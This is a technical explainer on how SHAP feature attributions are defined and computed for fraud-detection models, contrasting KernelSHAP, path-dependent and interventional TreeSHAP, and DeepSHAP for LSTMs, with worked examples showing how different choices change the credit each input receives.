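# What SHAP feature attributions can and cannot tell you about a sequential fraud-detection model

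## The fraud model and what a SHAP value is

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for dividing a single output of a machine-learning model among its inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it for predictive models in general in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Fraud teams use it on their alerts. When a model gives a payment a high fraud score, SHAP attributes part of the score to the amount, part to an unfamiliar device, and so on. A SHAP value is one input's share of the difference between a prediction and a base value. Some fraud models use a single row of figures about the payment. Others, such as LSTMs, process a customer's history event by event, so it is less obvious what should count as an input.

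Fraud is rare, which makes it harder to detect. In IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of 590,540 online card payments that Uddin used in *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026), about 3.5% of payments are fraudulent, which is a relatively high share. In one set of synthetic card payments that Zhao, Jiang and colleagues used in *ID2Pattern* (2026), the share is 0.12%. According to Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, detection is also difficult because customers' habits and fraudsters' methods change over time, and because investigators can check only a small set of transactions promptly.

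The model scores every payment, and scores above a threshold trigger alerts. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes five layers of control for card payments. Terminal checks and blocking rules act within milliseconds, before authorisation. Scoring rules and a data-driven model follow in near real time, and investigators, the only human layer, come last. The Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* explains that investigators usually have to contact the cardholder, so the size of the team limits how many alerts are worth raising. Other systems act on the score automatically. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the payment company Ant International that combines the score with business rules and returns a decision within 250 milliseconds. The company's budget allows it to intervene in 0.5% of payments, so the threshold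 is in effect the lowest score among the riskiest 0.5%.

Uddin trained several models on the earlier part of IEEE-CIS and tested them on the last fifth. With a threshold fixed in advance, the best single model caught 44% of the frauds, and 57% of its alerts were real fraud. Because the other 43% were false alarms, an analyst who opens an alert would like to know what about the payment raised its score.

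### One row or a whole history

A tabular model takes one row of numbers per payment. The usual choice for fraud is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, and XGBoost is the best-known software for building them. The set contains hundreds of small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it, and their outputs add up to the score. The model doesn't store a customer's earlier payments, so any history it uses must be summarised in engineered columns before it runs. Uddin's XGBoost model took 445 columns. Of these, 14 summarised the card's earlier payments, for instance the number in the previous 24 hours and the current amount relative to the card's average over the previous week.

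Summaries of this kind lose the order of events. *Multi-Stream Temporal Fusion for Financial Fraud Detection* (Dashti Moghaddam and Sciarrilli, 2026) gives the example of an account takeover in which a failed login from a new device is followed by a password reset and then a transfer to an unfamiliar recipient, all within 48 hours. Each step is unremarkable alone. Suppose two customers each have one failed login, one password reset and ten small purchases in the week before a large transfer. One forgot a password on Monday, reset it and then shopped as usual. The other made the purchases first, and the failed login and reset came minutes before the transfer. Seven-day counts of failed logins and password resets are 1 for both customers. A team could distinguish these cases by adding a column, such as the minutes since the last reset, but it would have to anticipate the need for one.

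A recurrent neural network takes the events themselves as input, in order. After each event it updates a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the events so far, and it computes the score from the final hidden state. Plain recurrent networks learn poorly from distant events because training passes an error signal backwards through the sequence, and repeated multiplication along the way tends to shrink that signal to almost nothing.

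The LSTM (long short-term memory) network, a design from 1997, reduces this problem with a second list of numbers, a memory $m_t$, and three gates that control it. Each gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current event and the previous hidden state. With $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, and $\tilde m_t$ for the new content that the current event offers, the update after event $t$ is

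$$m_t = g^{\text{forget}}_t \odot m_{t-1} + g^{\text{input}}_t \odot \tilde m_t, \qquad h_t = g^{\text{output}}_t \odot \tanh(m_t).$$

The forget gate sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate sets how much new content is added, and the output gate sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state $h_t$. In an idealized version of the takeover example, the input gate would open at the password reset, the forget gate would stay near 1 to keep the trace, and the output gate would open when the transfer arrives. In trained networks the gates' roles are seldom this distinct. But because the memory changes by addition, a forget gate near 1 lets both the trace and the training signal carry across many events.

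An explanation that varies only the current payment's features and holds the hidden state fixed cannot credit earlier events. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for an account-takeover model at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. The model uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is similar to an LSTM but has fewer gates. *TimeSHAP* lays out a customer's history as a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each event, so each cell is one feature of one event. SHAP can credit a whole row, a whole column or a cell, so anyone applying it to a sequential model must first decide what counts as an input.

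### LSTMs beside trees and transformers in 2026

Dashti Moghaddam and Sciarrilli of Amazon Web Services still call boosted trees the industry standard for fraud detection. The other alternative to the LSTM is the transformer, whose attention layers compare each event directly with others in the history instead of keeping a running summary. In *TREASURE*, Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) at Visa built a transformer for card histories and then swapped an LSTM into the same model, which gives a clean comparison of the two.

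The results below use three different measures, so only figures within a row are comparable. PR-AUC summarises the trade-off between the share of frauds a model catches and the share of its alerts that are correct. A random ranking scores roughly the fraud rate. AUROC is the chance that a random fraudulent case ranks above a random genuine one, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. Visa publishes only the third measure, the ratio of a model's performance to that of Visa's deployed system.

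| Comparison | Data | Measure | Boosted trees | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uddin | IEEE-CIS card payments | PR-AUC | 0.503 | 0.353 | 0.385 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Synthetic card payments | PR-AUC | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Synthetic transfers, money laundering | PR-AUC | 0.127 | 0.201 | 0.213 |
| Dashti Moghaddam and Sciarrilli | Synthetic bank customers | AUROC | 0.741 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
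| Yeh and colleagues | Visa card payments | Ratio to deployed system | – | 1.44 | 2.12 |

Whether trees or LSTMs perform better depends on the data. On IEEE-CIS, the trees did much better, and giving the LSTM a card's last eight payments raised its PR-AUC by only 0.017 over the same network without history. Dashti Moghaddam and Sciarrilli got the opposite result, but largely because they had designed their simulated customers so that summary columns would discriminate weakly and the timing of events strongly. They also limited each stream to 120 events, and they expect LSTMs to fall behind transformers on the histories of several thousand events that production systems use. Visa's figures, from histories of up to 512 payments, are consistent with this.

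Large payment companies are focusing on transformers. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business transactions, lists several models pretrained on payment histories, including PRAGMA, which was pretrained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users. Han and colleagues report that in a live test from June to October 2026, Ant International's transformer had a loss rate 37.88% below that of the company's boosted trees. That model also uses tabular columns and a graph of connections between users, so reading histories doesn't account for all of the reduction. LSTMs are an older design in 2026, but they still do well on short histories. The definition of a SHAP value is the same for transformers, boosted trees and LSTMs, since all three are functions that turn inputs into a score.

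### The Shapley formula

Many classifiers add up evidence in log-odds and convert the total to a probability at the end. For a fraud probability $p$, the log-odds are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so 0 means 50% and −4 means about 1.8%. By default, the SHAP software explains XGBoost classifiers in log-odds, according to the documentation of SHAP's *waterfall plot*. Adding 2 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds of fraud by about 7.4, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. Going from −4 to −2 raises the probability from 1.8% to 11.9%, and going from −2 to 0 raises it from 11.9% to 50%.

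To credit an input, one needs the score that the model would have given without it. Most trained models cannot run with blanks in arbitrary places, so something has to fill the gap. The usual filler is background data, a set of reference cases whose values stand in for the absent inputs. A coalition is a set of inputs that keep their real values while the rest are absent, and the value function $v$ gives the model's expected score for each coalition. In the form that Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, it is

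$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\,[\,f(x_S, Z_{\text{rest}})\,],$$

where $x_S$ holds the real values of the inputs in coalition $S$, and $Z$ is a case drawn from the background data that supplies everything else. With every input absent, $v(\varnothing)$ is simply the average score over the background data. This is the base value. With every input present, $v$ equals the actual score.

This version draws the fillers without regard to the kept values. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses fillers that fit the kept values, but they then drop that requirement as an approximation by assuming that the inputs are independent. The difference matters a lot when inputs are related, as amounts and merchants are.

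The rule for dividing the score comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing a payoff among players who cooperate. Let the players join one at a time, and give each the change in the total at the moment of joining. That change depends on who is already there, so average it over all possible orders. The average is the player's Shapley value. With inputs as players, $F$ for the set of all inputs and $n$ for their number, the SHAP value of input $i$ is

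$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in expected score when input $i$ joins coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $2^n$ coalitions, too many to enumerate for a typical model with hundreds of columns, so software uses shortcuts or sampling.

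Shapley started from conditions, or axioms, that a fair division should meet and proved that this average is the only rule that meets them. Sobolev lists three axioms in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Shapley value*. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) split one of them into two in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*.

The condition that matters most to a fraud team is efficiency, which means an analyst can add the SHAP values to the base value and get exactly the score on the alert. Lundberg and Lee call the corresponding property local accuracy. Symmetry gives equal credit to two inputs that make the same difference to every coalition. The dummy condition gives zero to an input that never makes any difference. Linearity says that if a model's score is the sum of two parts, each input's SHAP value is the sum of its SHAP values for those parts. This is useful for boosted trees,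 where the score is a sum over trees. Lundberg and Lee add a guarantee that if the model changes so that an input's contribution to each coalition grows or stays the same, its SHAP value does not fall.

The theorem fixes how to divide the total once someone has chosen the value function $v$, which means deciding what it is for a feature to be "absent". These guarantees don't establish that the choice was sensible, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that different choices give very different credits for the same model and the same case.

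### A worked example

Take a model with two yes-or-no inputs. $A$ is 1 for a large amount, and $N$ is 1 for a device new to the customer. The log-odds of fraud are

$$f = -4 + A + N + 2AN.$$

The last term makes a large payment from a new device more suspicious than the two facts would be separately. Suppose the background data is one ordinary payment with $A=0$ and $N=0$, and the alert is a payment with $A=1$ and $N=1$. There are four coalitions.

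| Inputs kept at their real values | Log-odds | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None (base value) | −4 | 1.8% |
| $A$ | −3 | 4.7% |
| $N$ | −3 | 4.7% |
| $A$ and $N$ (actual score) | 0 | 50% |

We can add two inputs in two orders. If we add the amount first, it raises the score from −4 to −3, a contribution of 1, and the device then raises it from −3 to 0, a contribution of 3. In the other order, the device contributes 1 and the amount contributes 3. Each input's SHAP value is its average contribution, 2, and the two values add up to 4, the difference between −4 and 0.

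Each SHAP value of 2 consists of the input's own term, worth 1, and half of the joint term, which adds another 1. The even split comes from the averaging, not from $f$. A SHAP value of 2 also doesn't mean that the score would drop by 2 without that input. The same payment from a familiar device scores −3, which is 3 lower.

In a tabular model, $N$ would be an engineered column, and SHAP could assign the credit for newness to that column. An LSTM that takes only raw device identifiers has no such column. Zhao and colleagues observe that a sudden switch of device may signal a takeover whatever the new identifier is. The evidence is then the difference between the last event and the earlier ones, and SHAP may split the credit between the new device and the old payments that made another device look normal.

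These SHAP values explain only one payment. For a large payment from a familiar device, with the same reference, the amount gets 1 and the device gets 0. A large amount can therefore get a SHAP value of 1 in one payment and 2 in another under the same model. To summarise many cases, analysts commonly average the size of each input's SHAP values, ignoring the sign. Uddin ranked columns this way over 20,000 training transactions.

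Suppose that, of 100 payments, 90 are ordinary, 6 are large, 3 come from a new device, and 1 is both large and from a new device. The average is 0.08 for the amount and 0.05 for the device. The summary therefore ranks the amount first, although the two features have equal SHAP values in the one payment that deserves an alert. If more of the 100 payments came from new devices, the ranking could reverse without any change to $f$. Because a summary depends on the population of payments as well as the model, it is a poor way to explain to a customer why the bank stopped a particular payment.

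Even for a single payment, people disagree about what the two 2s show. Bento and colleagues treat such values as a useful tool for checking whether a model picks up the cues that a fraud team's analysts know. Others insist that users must choose between values that describe the model, meaning the formula $f$ alone, and values that describe the data, which also reflect how large amounts and new devices occur together. A causal objection is that no SHAP value can show that new devices cause fraud unless someone supplies a causal model. Uddin gives a similar caution about the attributions for IEEE-CIS. The most sceptical view is that SHAP values cannot support claims about how the model behaves when its inputs change, and the gap between a credit of 2 and a drop of 3 gives a first idea of why.

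## How SHAP values are computed for tabular fraud models

The Shapley formula requires the value of all $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ inputs, since each input can be kept or absent. Each input's SHAP value uses all of these coalitions, grouped into $2^{n-1}$ pairs that differ only in whether that input is kept.

A model with ten columns has 1,024 coalitions, one with twenty has about a million, and Uddin's XGBoost model, with 445, has about $10^{134}$. Each coalition's value is also an average over background data, so explaining one alert from a twenty-column model with 100 background rows would take over 100 million model scores.

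An exact calculation for an arbitrary model can't safely skip any coalition, because the model may react to one combination of inputs in a way that no other combination reveals. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) notes that this calculation is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast for every kind of model as inputs are added. A fraud team can either estimate the values from a sample of coalitions with KernelSHAP, which works for any model, or use an algorithm that exploits the structure of its particular model, such as TreeSHAP.

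### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP and KernelSHAP in the same 2017 paper. KernelSHAP requires only the ability to send inputs to the model and read its scores.

KernelSHAP first chooses coalitions. According to *RelShap* (2026), it spreads its sampling probability over coalition sizes and then draws coalitions of each size. If the budget is larger than the number of coalitions, it uses them all.

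Next, the software fills in the features absent from the coalition. For a coalition $S$ of the amount and the device, it copies the alert once for each background row, overwrites all the other columns with that row's values, and averages the model's scores for the copies to get $v(S)$.

The last step is a weighted linear regression. KernelSHAP looks for the numbers $\phi_0, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ that minimise

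$$\sum_{S} w(|S|)\,\Bigl[v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad w(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

Here $w$ is the Shapley kernel, which gives the method its name, and $s$ is the number of inputs in the coalition. With ten inputs, a coalition of one or nine inputs has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight because they come closest to isolating a single input, either on its own or as the last to join. For the empty and full coalitions, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the fit must pass through both exactly. This makes $\phi_0$ the base value and ensures that the SHAP values add up to the rest of the score.

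Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression returns exactly the Shapley values when fitted on all coalitions. Their intuition is that a Shapley value is a difference between averages, and an average is the least-squares estimate for a set of numbers, so a regression with suitable weights should reproduce the Shapley value. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) traces a precedent for this result in economics to Charnes and colleagues in 1988.

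The regression is linear in whether each input is kept or absent for this one payment, and it doesn't require the fraud model to be linear. Its coefficients are correct Shapley values even when it fits the coalition values poorly. In the earlier two-input example, the coalition values were −4, −3, −3 and 0, and the SHAP values were 2 and 2, so the fitted equation predicts −2 for the large amount alone, where the model's score is −3.

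#### Sampling error and cost

SHAP values computed from a sample of coalitions are estimates that approach the true values as the number of sampled coalitions approaches $2^n$. Regression uses a limited sample efficiently because each coalition's value helps to estimate every coefficient, whereas in direct sampling methods, as *PolySHAP* (2026) points out, each value informs at most two SHAP values. The same paper reports that, of the improvements to sampling, drawing each coalition together with its complement increases accuracy the most. Some error remains, so two runs on the same alert can rank its features differently.

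KernelExplainer evaluates $2n + 2048$ coalitions by default for a model with $n$ inputs, according to SHAP's documentation. That covers every coalition for models with up to 11 inputs. For Uddin's 445 columns, the default is 2,938 coalitions. With 100 background rows, the model then computes 293,800 scores to explain a single alert.

Another default matters more for wide fraud models. Since version 0.47, KernelExplainer selects ten features before the final fit and gives the rest a SHAP value of zero. An analyst who explains a 445-column model with the default settings will therefore see at least 435 zeros, even if the model uses those columns. Checking the sum won't reveal the problem, because the fit divides the whole difference between the score and the baseline among the ten selected features. Users can change this default with the `l1_reg` argument.

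Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one GPU to explain 9,000 cases from a ten-column credit dataset, or nearly ten seconds per case, using 100 background rows and up to 1,024 coalitions. For a medical dataset with 333 features and 10,745 visits, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues estimated that keeping the random error below 1% of the tenth-largest feature's effect would take almost two days of processor time. Running times like these are tolerable for a handful of disputed alerts, but awkward for a team that wants to explain every alert or summarize attributions over a year of payments.

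### Why trees are easier

Boosted trees avoid most of this computation. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes the TreeSHAP algorithm in full, and the 2019 paper added a version that uses background rows.

Linearity simplifies the computation because it lets the software explain each tree separately and add up the results. A column that no split in a tree uses gets a SHAP value of zero for that tree, and this applies to most of the 445 columns in any given tree.

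The second comes from the paths. For example, a tree might split first on $N$, whether the device is new, and then, for new devices only, on $A$, whether the amount is large. A thousand training payments end up in its three leaves.

| Leaf | Log-odds | Training rows |
|---|---|---|
| $N=0$ | −4 | 900, of which 100 have $A=1$ |
| $N=1$, $A=0$ | −3 | 60 |
| $N=1$, $A=1$ | 0 | 40 |

Unlike the formula in the earlier example, this tree ignores the amount when the device is familiar.

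Suppose we want the expected score for an alert with $A=1$ and $N=1$ when only some inputs are kept. TreeSHAP's original version starts at the top. At a split on a kept feature, it follows the alert's branch. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. The expected score is then a sum over leaves, and each leaf's term is a product:

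$$v(S) = \sum_{\ell} c_\ell \prod_{j \in \text{path}(\ell) \cap S} m_{\ell j} \prod_{j \in \text{path}(\ell) \setminus S} q_{\ell j}.$$

Here $c_\ell$ is the leaf's score. The factor $m_{\ell j}$ is 1 if the alert's value of feature $j$ leads towards the leaf and 0 if it leads away, and $q_{\ell j}$ is the share of training rows that took the leaf's branch at the splits on $j$. For example, when only $N$ is kept, the leaf at −3 contributes $-3 \times 1 \times 0.6 = -1.8$. The leaf at −4 contributes nothing, because the alert's new device leads away from it.

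A leaf's term depends only on the features along its path, at most $D$ of them in a tree of depth $D$, and the Shapley formula weights coalitions only by their size. The algorithm can therefore carry one running total per coalition size down each path, updating the totals at every split, instead of listing every coalition. At the leaf, it removes each feature's factor from the totals to find that feature's credit.

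For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and maximum depth $D$, and data with $n$ columns, Tree SHAP reduces the number of steps from the order of $TLn2^n$ to $TLD^2$. With 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 columns, the number falls from about $10^{38}$ to about $10^8$. Lundberg, Erion and Lee explained a prediction from an XGBoost model of this size in 0.08 seconds.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) has since sped up the computation without changing how the values are defined. It uses the fact that a Shapley value can be written as an integral. If every other feature is present with probability $p$, the Shapley value is the feature's expected contribution averaged over all $p$ from 0 to 1. For a tree, the expected contribution is a polynomial in $p$, and evaluating it at eight fixed points was enough for the full precision of the output. On twelve XGBoost benchmarks,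 the method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU. XGBoost's release notes for 3.3.0 (June 2026) list it as the replacement for the old code.

### The two settings of TreeSHAP

The version just described is *path-dependent*. It needs no background data because the training counts stored in the tree take their place.

The *interventional* setting uses actual background rows and fills in absent features as KernelSHAP does. It compares the alert with one background row at a time. If both would take the same branch at a split, the coalition doesn't affect the path. If they would take different branches, the path follows the alert when the coalition includes the split's feature and the background row when it doesn't. A coalition therefore reaches a given leaf only if it includes certain features and excludes certain others, and a short formula gives the total Shapley weight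 of the coalitions that do. The algorithm averages the results over the $R$ background rows, so its running time is of order $TRL$ and grows in proportion to the number of rows. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues used 200 background rows in their experiments.

According to SHAP's documentation, TreeExplainer's current default setting is "auto", which means interventional if the user passes background data and path-dependent otherwise. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), this setting changed in version 0.47 in March 2025, and no release up to 0.52, in May 2026, lists a new default. Older tutorials may still give "interventional" as the default.

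`TreeExplainer(model)` and `TreeExplainer(model, data)` return different kinds of SHAP values. For XGBoost models, `TreeExplainer(model)` uses XGBoost's own code and returns path-dependent values, as does XGBoost's `pred_contribs=True` option. Wettenstein and colleagues describe the path-dependent setting as more widely used in practice because of its speed.

### One tree, two answers

We can calculate both by hand for the small tree above. The alert again has $A=1$ and $N=1$, and the background data for the interventional setting are the same 1,000 training rows.

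| | Path-dependent | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| No inputs kept (base value) | −3.78 | −3.78 |
| Only $A$ kept | −3.60 | −3.60 |
| Only $N$ kept | −1.80 | −2.58 |
| Both kept (actual score) | 0 | 0 |
| **SHAP value of $N$** | **2.79** | **2.40** |
| **SHAP value of $A$** | **0.99** | **1.38** |

The two columns of coalition scores differ only in the row where the new device is kept and the amount is absent. For that row, the algorithm has to estimate how often the amount would be large. In the path-dependent setting, it uses only the 100 training rows that reached the split on amount, of which 40% have a large amount, and gets $0.6 \times (-3) + 0.4 \times 0 = -1.80$. In the interventional setting, it uses all 1,000 rows, of which 14% have a large amount, and gets $0.86 \times (-3) + 0.14 \times 0 = -2.58$.

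Each feature's SHAP value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the device and the amount can be added. In the path-dependent setting, the device contributes 1.98 if it is added first and 3.60 if it is added second, which averages 2.79. The amount contributes 0.18 if first and 1.80 if second, which averages 0.99. In the interventional setting, the device contributes 1.20 if first and 3.60 if second, and the amount contributes 0.18 if first and 2.58 if second.

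Both pairs of SHAP values add up to 3.78, the difference between the base value and the score, so SHAP's built-in check of that sum would pass in both cases. But the device gets nearly three times as much credit as the amount in one setting and less than twice as much in the other.

KernelSHAP with the same 1,000 background rows also gives 2.40 for the device and 1.38 for the amount. Its regression fits only two coalitions, the device alone and the amount alone, and weights them equally. The device alone adds 1.20 and the amount alone adds 0.18. The regression splits the remaining 2.40 of the 3.78 total equally, adding 1.20 to each.

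TreeExplainer has a rougher option, `approximate=True`, which uses only the order in which the tree makes its splits. Here it would give 1.98 to the device and 1.80 to the amount. According to SHAP's documentation, this option puts too much weight on lower splits, and the amount gets almost twice its path-dependent SHAP value.

### What "exact" means

The documentation calls TreeSHAP "fast and exact", and both settings in the log-odds example above fit that description. Neither samples coalitions, so a second run on the same model, alert and background gives the same numbers apart from rounding. But the settings give the device different credit, 2.79 and 2.40, because each figure is exact only for its own value function, meaning its rule for handling an absent amount. KernelSHAP has the same limitation even when its regression includes every coalition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*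 (2026) points out that KernelSHAP's correctness depends on the value function that supplies the regression's targets.

The path-dependent rule also depends on how the tree is arranged. Suppose training had put the split on the amount at the top and a split on the device below it on both sides. With the right leaf values, the new tree gives every possible payment the same score as the old one. The interventional SHAP values stay at 2.40 for the device and 1.38 for the amount. The path-dependent values change from 2.79 and 0.99 to 2.03 and 1.75, so the credit for the amount rises by about three-quarters.

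This happens because the path-dependent setting treats the top feature differently from the lower one. When the top feature is kept, the counts further down come only from training rows that share its value, so the filler is consistent with it. When the top feature is absent, the algorithm uses the counts for all rows, even if the lower feature is kept and makes some of those rows unlikely. In the original tree, keeping only the amount gives −3.60, but the average score among the 140 training payments with a large amount is −2.86. A value function that always used fillers consistent with the kept inputs would give SHAP values of 2.42 for the device and 1.36 for the amount. The path-dependent values match neither these nor the interventional values.

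*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom et al., 2023), from the research group of the card issuer Discover, shows the same thing in general. Its example uses two trees that compute the same function and whose first splits separate the training data almost equally well. Either tree could plausibly come out of training, so the comparison matters even though training produces only one. Under the path-dependent setting, the top-ranked feature differs between the two trees for at least 27% of the data. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives a pair of equivalent trees in which the same feature has a positive SHAP value in one and a negative value in the other.

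These examples are single small trees, whereas a boosted model has hundreds, which may split on the same features in different orders, so some of the differences may cancel. In the fraud example, the device's attribution averages 2.41 over the two arrangements, very close to the interventional value of 2.40. The differences are not guaranteed to cancel in a trained model, because boosting tends to put the most informative features near the top repeatedly. A team that wants attributions to depend only on the model's scores and a stated background should pass that background explicitly. Doing so does not settle whether the interventional rule is the right one for correlated inputs.

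SHAP values can also be inexact when a team asks for them in probabilities instead of log-odds, an option TreeExplainer offers only in the interventional setting. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues explain that there is no simple way to convert Shapley values exactly when the output passes through a nonlinear function, such as the one from log-odds to probability, so the algorithm approximates. For each background row, it calculates the values in log-odds and scales them all by the same factor so that they add up to the change in probability.

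With one ordinary payment, $A=0$ and $N=0$, as the whole background, the original tree's SHAP values in log-odds are 2.5 for the device and 1.5 for the amount. The probability of fraud rises from 1.8% to 50%, and scaling the log-odds values to add up to this rise of 48.2 percentage points gives the device 30.1 points and the amount 18.1. The probability is 1.8% with only the amount kept and 4.7% with only the device kept, so applying the Shapley formula directly to the probabilities gives the device 25.6 points and the amount 22.6.

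## How SHAP values are computed for an LSTM

TreeSHAP relies on short decision paths, which an LSTM doesn't have. A fraud team can instead estimate SHAP values from the network's internal calculations, as DeepSHAP and expected gradients do, or from the scores the model gives to altered histories, as KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP do. With either approach, the team first has to decide what counts as an input.

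### Three ways to treat the history

Consider a customer with two events, a login from a new device followed by a large payment from a new device. Let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be 1 if the device is new at each event, and let $A_2$ be 1 if the payment is large. Suppose the log-odds of fraud are

$$f = -5 + N_1 + A_2 + 3N_1N_2A_2.$$

The last term raises the score only when all three signs occur together. In the background history, every input is 0 and the log-odds score is −5, which corresponds to a fraud probability of 0.7%. The alert has a score of 0, which corresponds to 50%.

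Bento and colleagues discuss three ways to explain such a score. The simplest is to freeze the hidden state and vary only the current event, as an earlier study of intensive-care mortality did. After this login, an ordinary payment scores −4, so −4 becomes the base value. The payment's device gets a SHAP value of 1.5 and its amount gets 2.5. These values compare the payment with an ordinary payment by a customer with the same history. The login gets no attribution, although the same large payment would have scored −4 without the login.

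Another way is to treat the hidden state as one extra input, which is either kept or replaced as a whole. In an LSTM, the cell state has to be replaced along with it, or information about the old events remains. This gives the entire history a single SHAP value, so an analyst can't separate the contribution of a password reset last night from that of a login last month.

TimeSHAP alters events throughout the sequence. If each event is one input, the login and the payment each get a SHAP value of 2.5.

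| What the explanation varies | Base value | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Current event only | −4 | Device now 1.5, amount 2.5 |
| Current event, and the past as one block | −5 | Past 2, device now 1, amount 2 |
| Every event | −5 | Login 2.5, payment 2.5 |

All three rows are correct for the same model and the same alert. Freezing the history suits an analyst who wants to know what is odd about this payment for this customer, but not one investigating an account takeover, where the evidence may lie mostly in earlier events. In Feedzai's takeover data, the current event accounted for only 41% of the score on average.

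### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. DeepLIFT runs the network on the case being explained and on a reference case, and records how much each unit's output differs between the two runs. It then works backwards from the difference in the score, dividing each unit's difference among the units that feed it.

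In a linear step, an input's share is its weight times the difference in its value. For a nonlinear function of one number, such as tanh, the Rescale rule keeps the shares in the same proportions and scales them to fit the change in output. If a unit computes $y = \sigma(z)$ from a weighted sum $z$ of inputs $x_j$ with weights $w_j$, and the superscript $b$ marks the reference run, then input $j$ gets

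$$C_j = w_j\,(x_j - x_j^b)\;\frac{\sigma(z) - \sigma(z^b)}{z - z^b}.$$

Lundberg and Lee's original DeepSHAP used one reference, the average of the inputs. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) showed that using this single reference is correct for linear models but not in general. A marginal SHAP value is an average of comparisons with individual background cases, so their version runs DeepLIFT against each background case and averages the results. For an LSTM, each background case is a whole history. According to SHAP's documentation, the running time of DeepExplainer, the package's version of DeepSHAP, grows in proportion to the number of background cases, and 100 of them give a good estimate of the expected score.

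Using more background cases still doesn't make the method exact. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classes DeepSHAP's estimates as biased, and the bias comes from the local rules. Suppose a unit adds 2 for a new device and 1 for a large amount, then outputs only the excess over 1. It outputs 2 when both signs are present, 1 for the device alone and 0 for the amount alone, so the Shapley values are 1.5 for the device and 0.5 for the amount. The Rescale rule instead divides the output in proportion to each sign's share of the weighted sum. The device supplied two-thirds of that sum, so it gets 1.33 and the amount gets 0.67. Chen and colleagues prove that their propagation returns the exact marginal values if every step is linear, but no LSTM meets that condition.

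#### What the gates do to the credit

An LSTM's gates also multiply, and the Rescale rule doesn't cover that step, because it handles functions of one input and a product has two. According to SHAP's package description, its implementation applies the Shapley formula to products as well. For a gate $g$ and a signal $s$, averaging over the two orders gives

$$C_g = (g - g^b)\,\frac{s + s^b}{2}, \qquad C_s = (s - s^b)\,\frac{g + g^b}{2}.$$

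The two shares add up to $gs - g^b s^b$, and for one product considered alone they are the exact Shapley values.

DeepSHAP's values can differ from exact Shapley values when one product feeds into another. Suppose a password reset leaves a trace in the LSTM's memory, which is then multiplied by two gates in turn, both controlled by later events. The trace and both gates are 0 in the background history and 1 in the alert. All three must be 1 for the output to be 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. DeepSHAP works backward from the output, so it splits the last product first, giving 1/2 to the later gate and 1/2 to the product of the trace and the earlier gate. It then splits that second half equally, giving the trace and the earlier gate 1/4 each. With five gates in a row, DeepSHAP would give the trace 1/32 instead of 1/6.

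Trained gates rarely switch fully from 0 to 1 between two histories. If a gate has the same value in both, it receives no credit and none is lost from the trace. So the distortion should be greatest for alerts whose gate values differ most from those in the background cases. In this example the distortion favours recent events over old ones, which matters to an investigator looking for the start of a takeover.

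Other methods for explaining LSTMs divide the credit for a product differently. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) compares several rules for layer-wise relevance propagation, a related method that passes the score itself backwards. One rule splits the credit equally between gate and signal, and another splits it in proportion. The rule that the paper justifies for standard LSTMs gives all the credit to the signal, on the grounds that a gate controls the flow of information and isn't information itself. Under that rule, if a transfer opens a gate and releases the trace of a password reset, the reset gets all the credit for that product. The Shapley split would divide the credit between the reset and the transfer, so an analyst deciding which event to look at first could get a different answer from each method.

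#### Speed and its price

DeepSHAP was several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP when Chen and colleagues tested it on a simulated lending system with 22 original features. In that system, a fraud score and a credit score fed a final model. The same approach works when an LSTM's output feeds into boosted trees. Interventional TreeSHAP divides the final score among the trees' inputs, and the Rescale rule then divides the LSTM's share among its input events.

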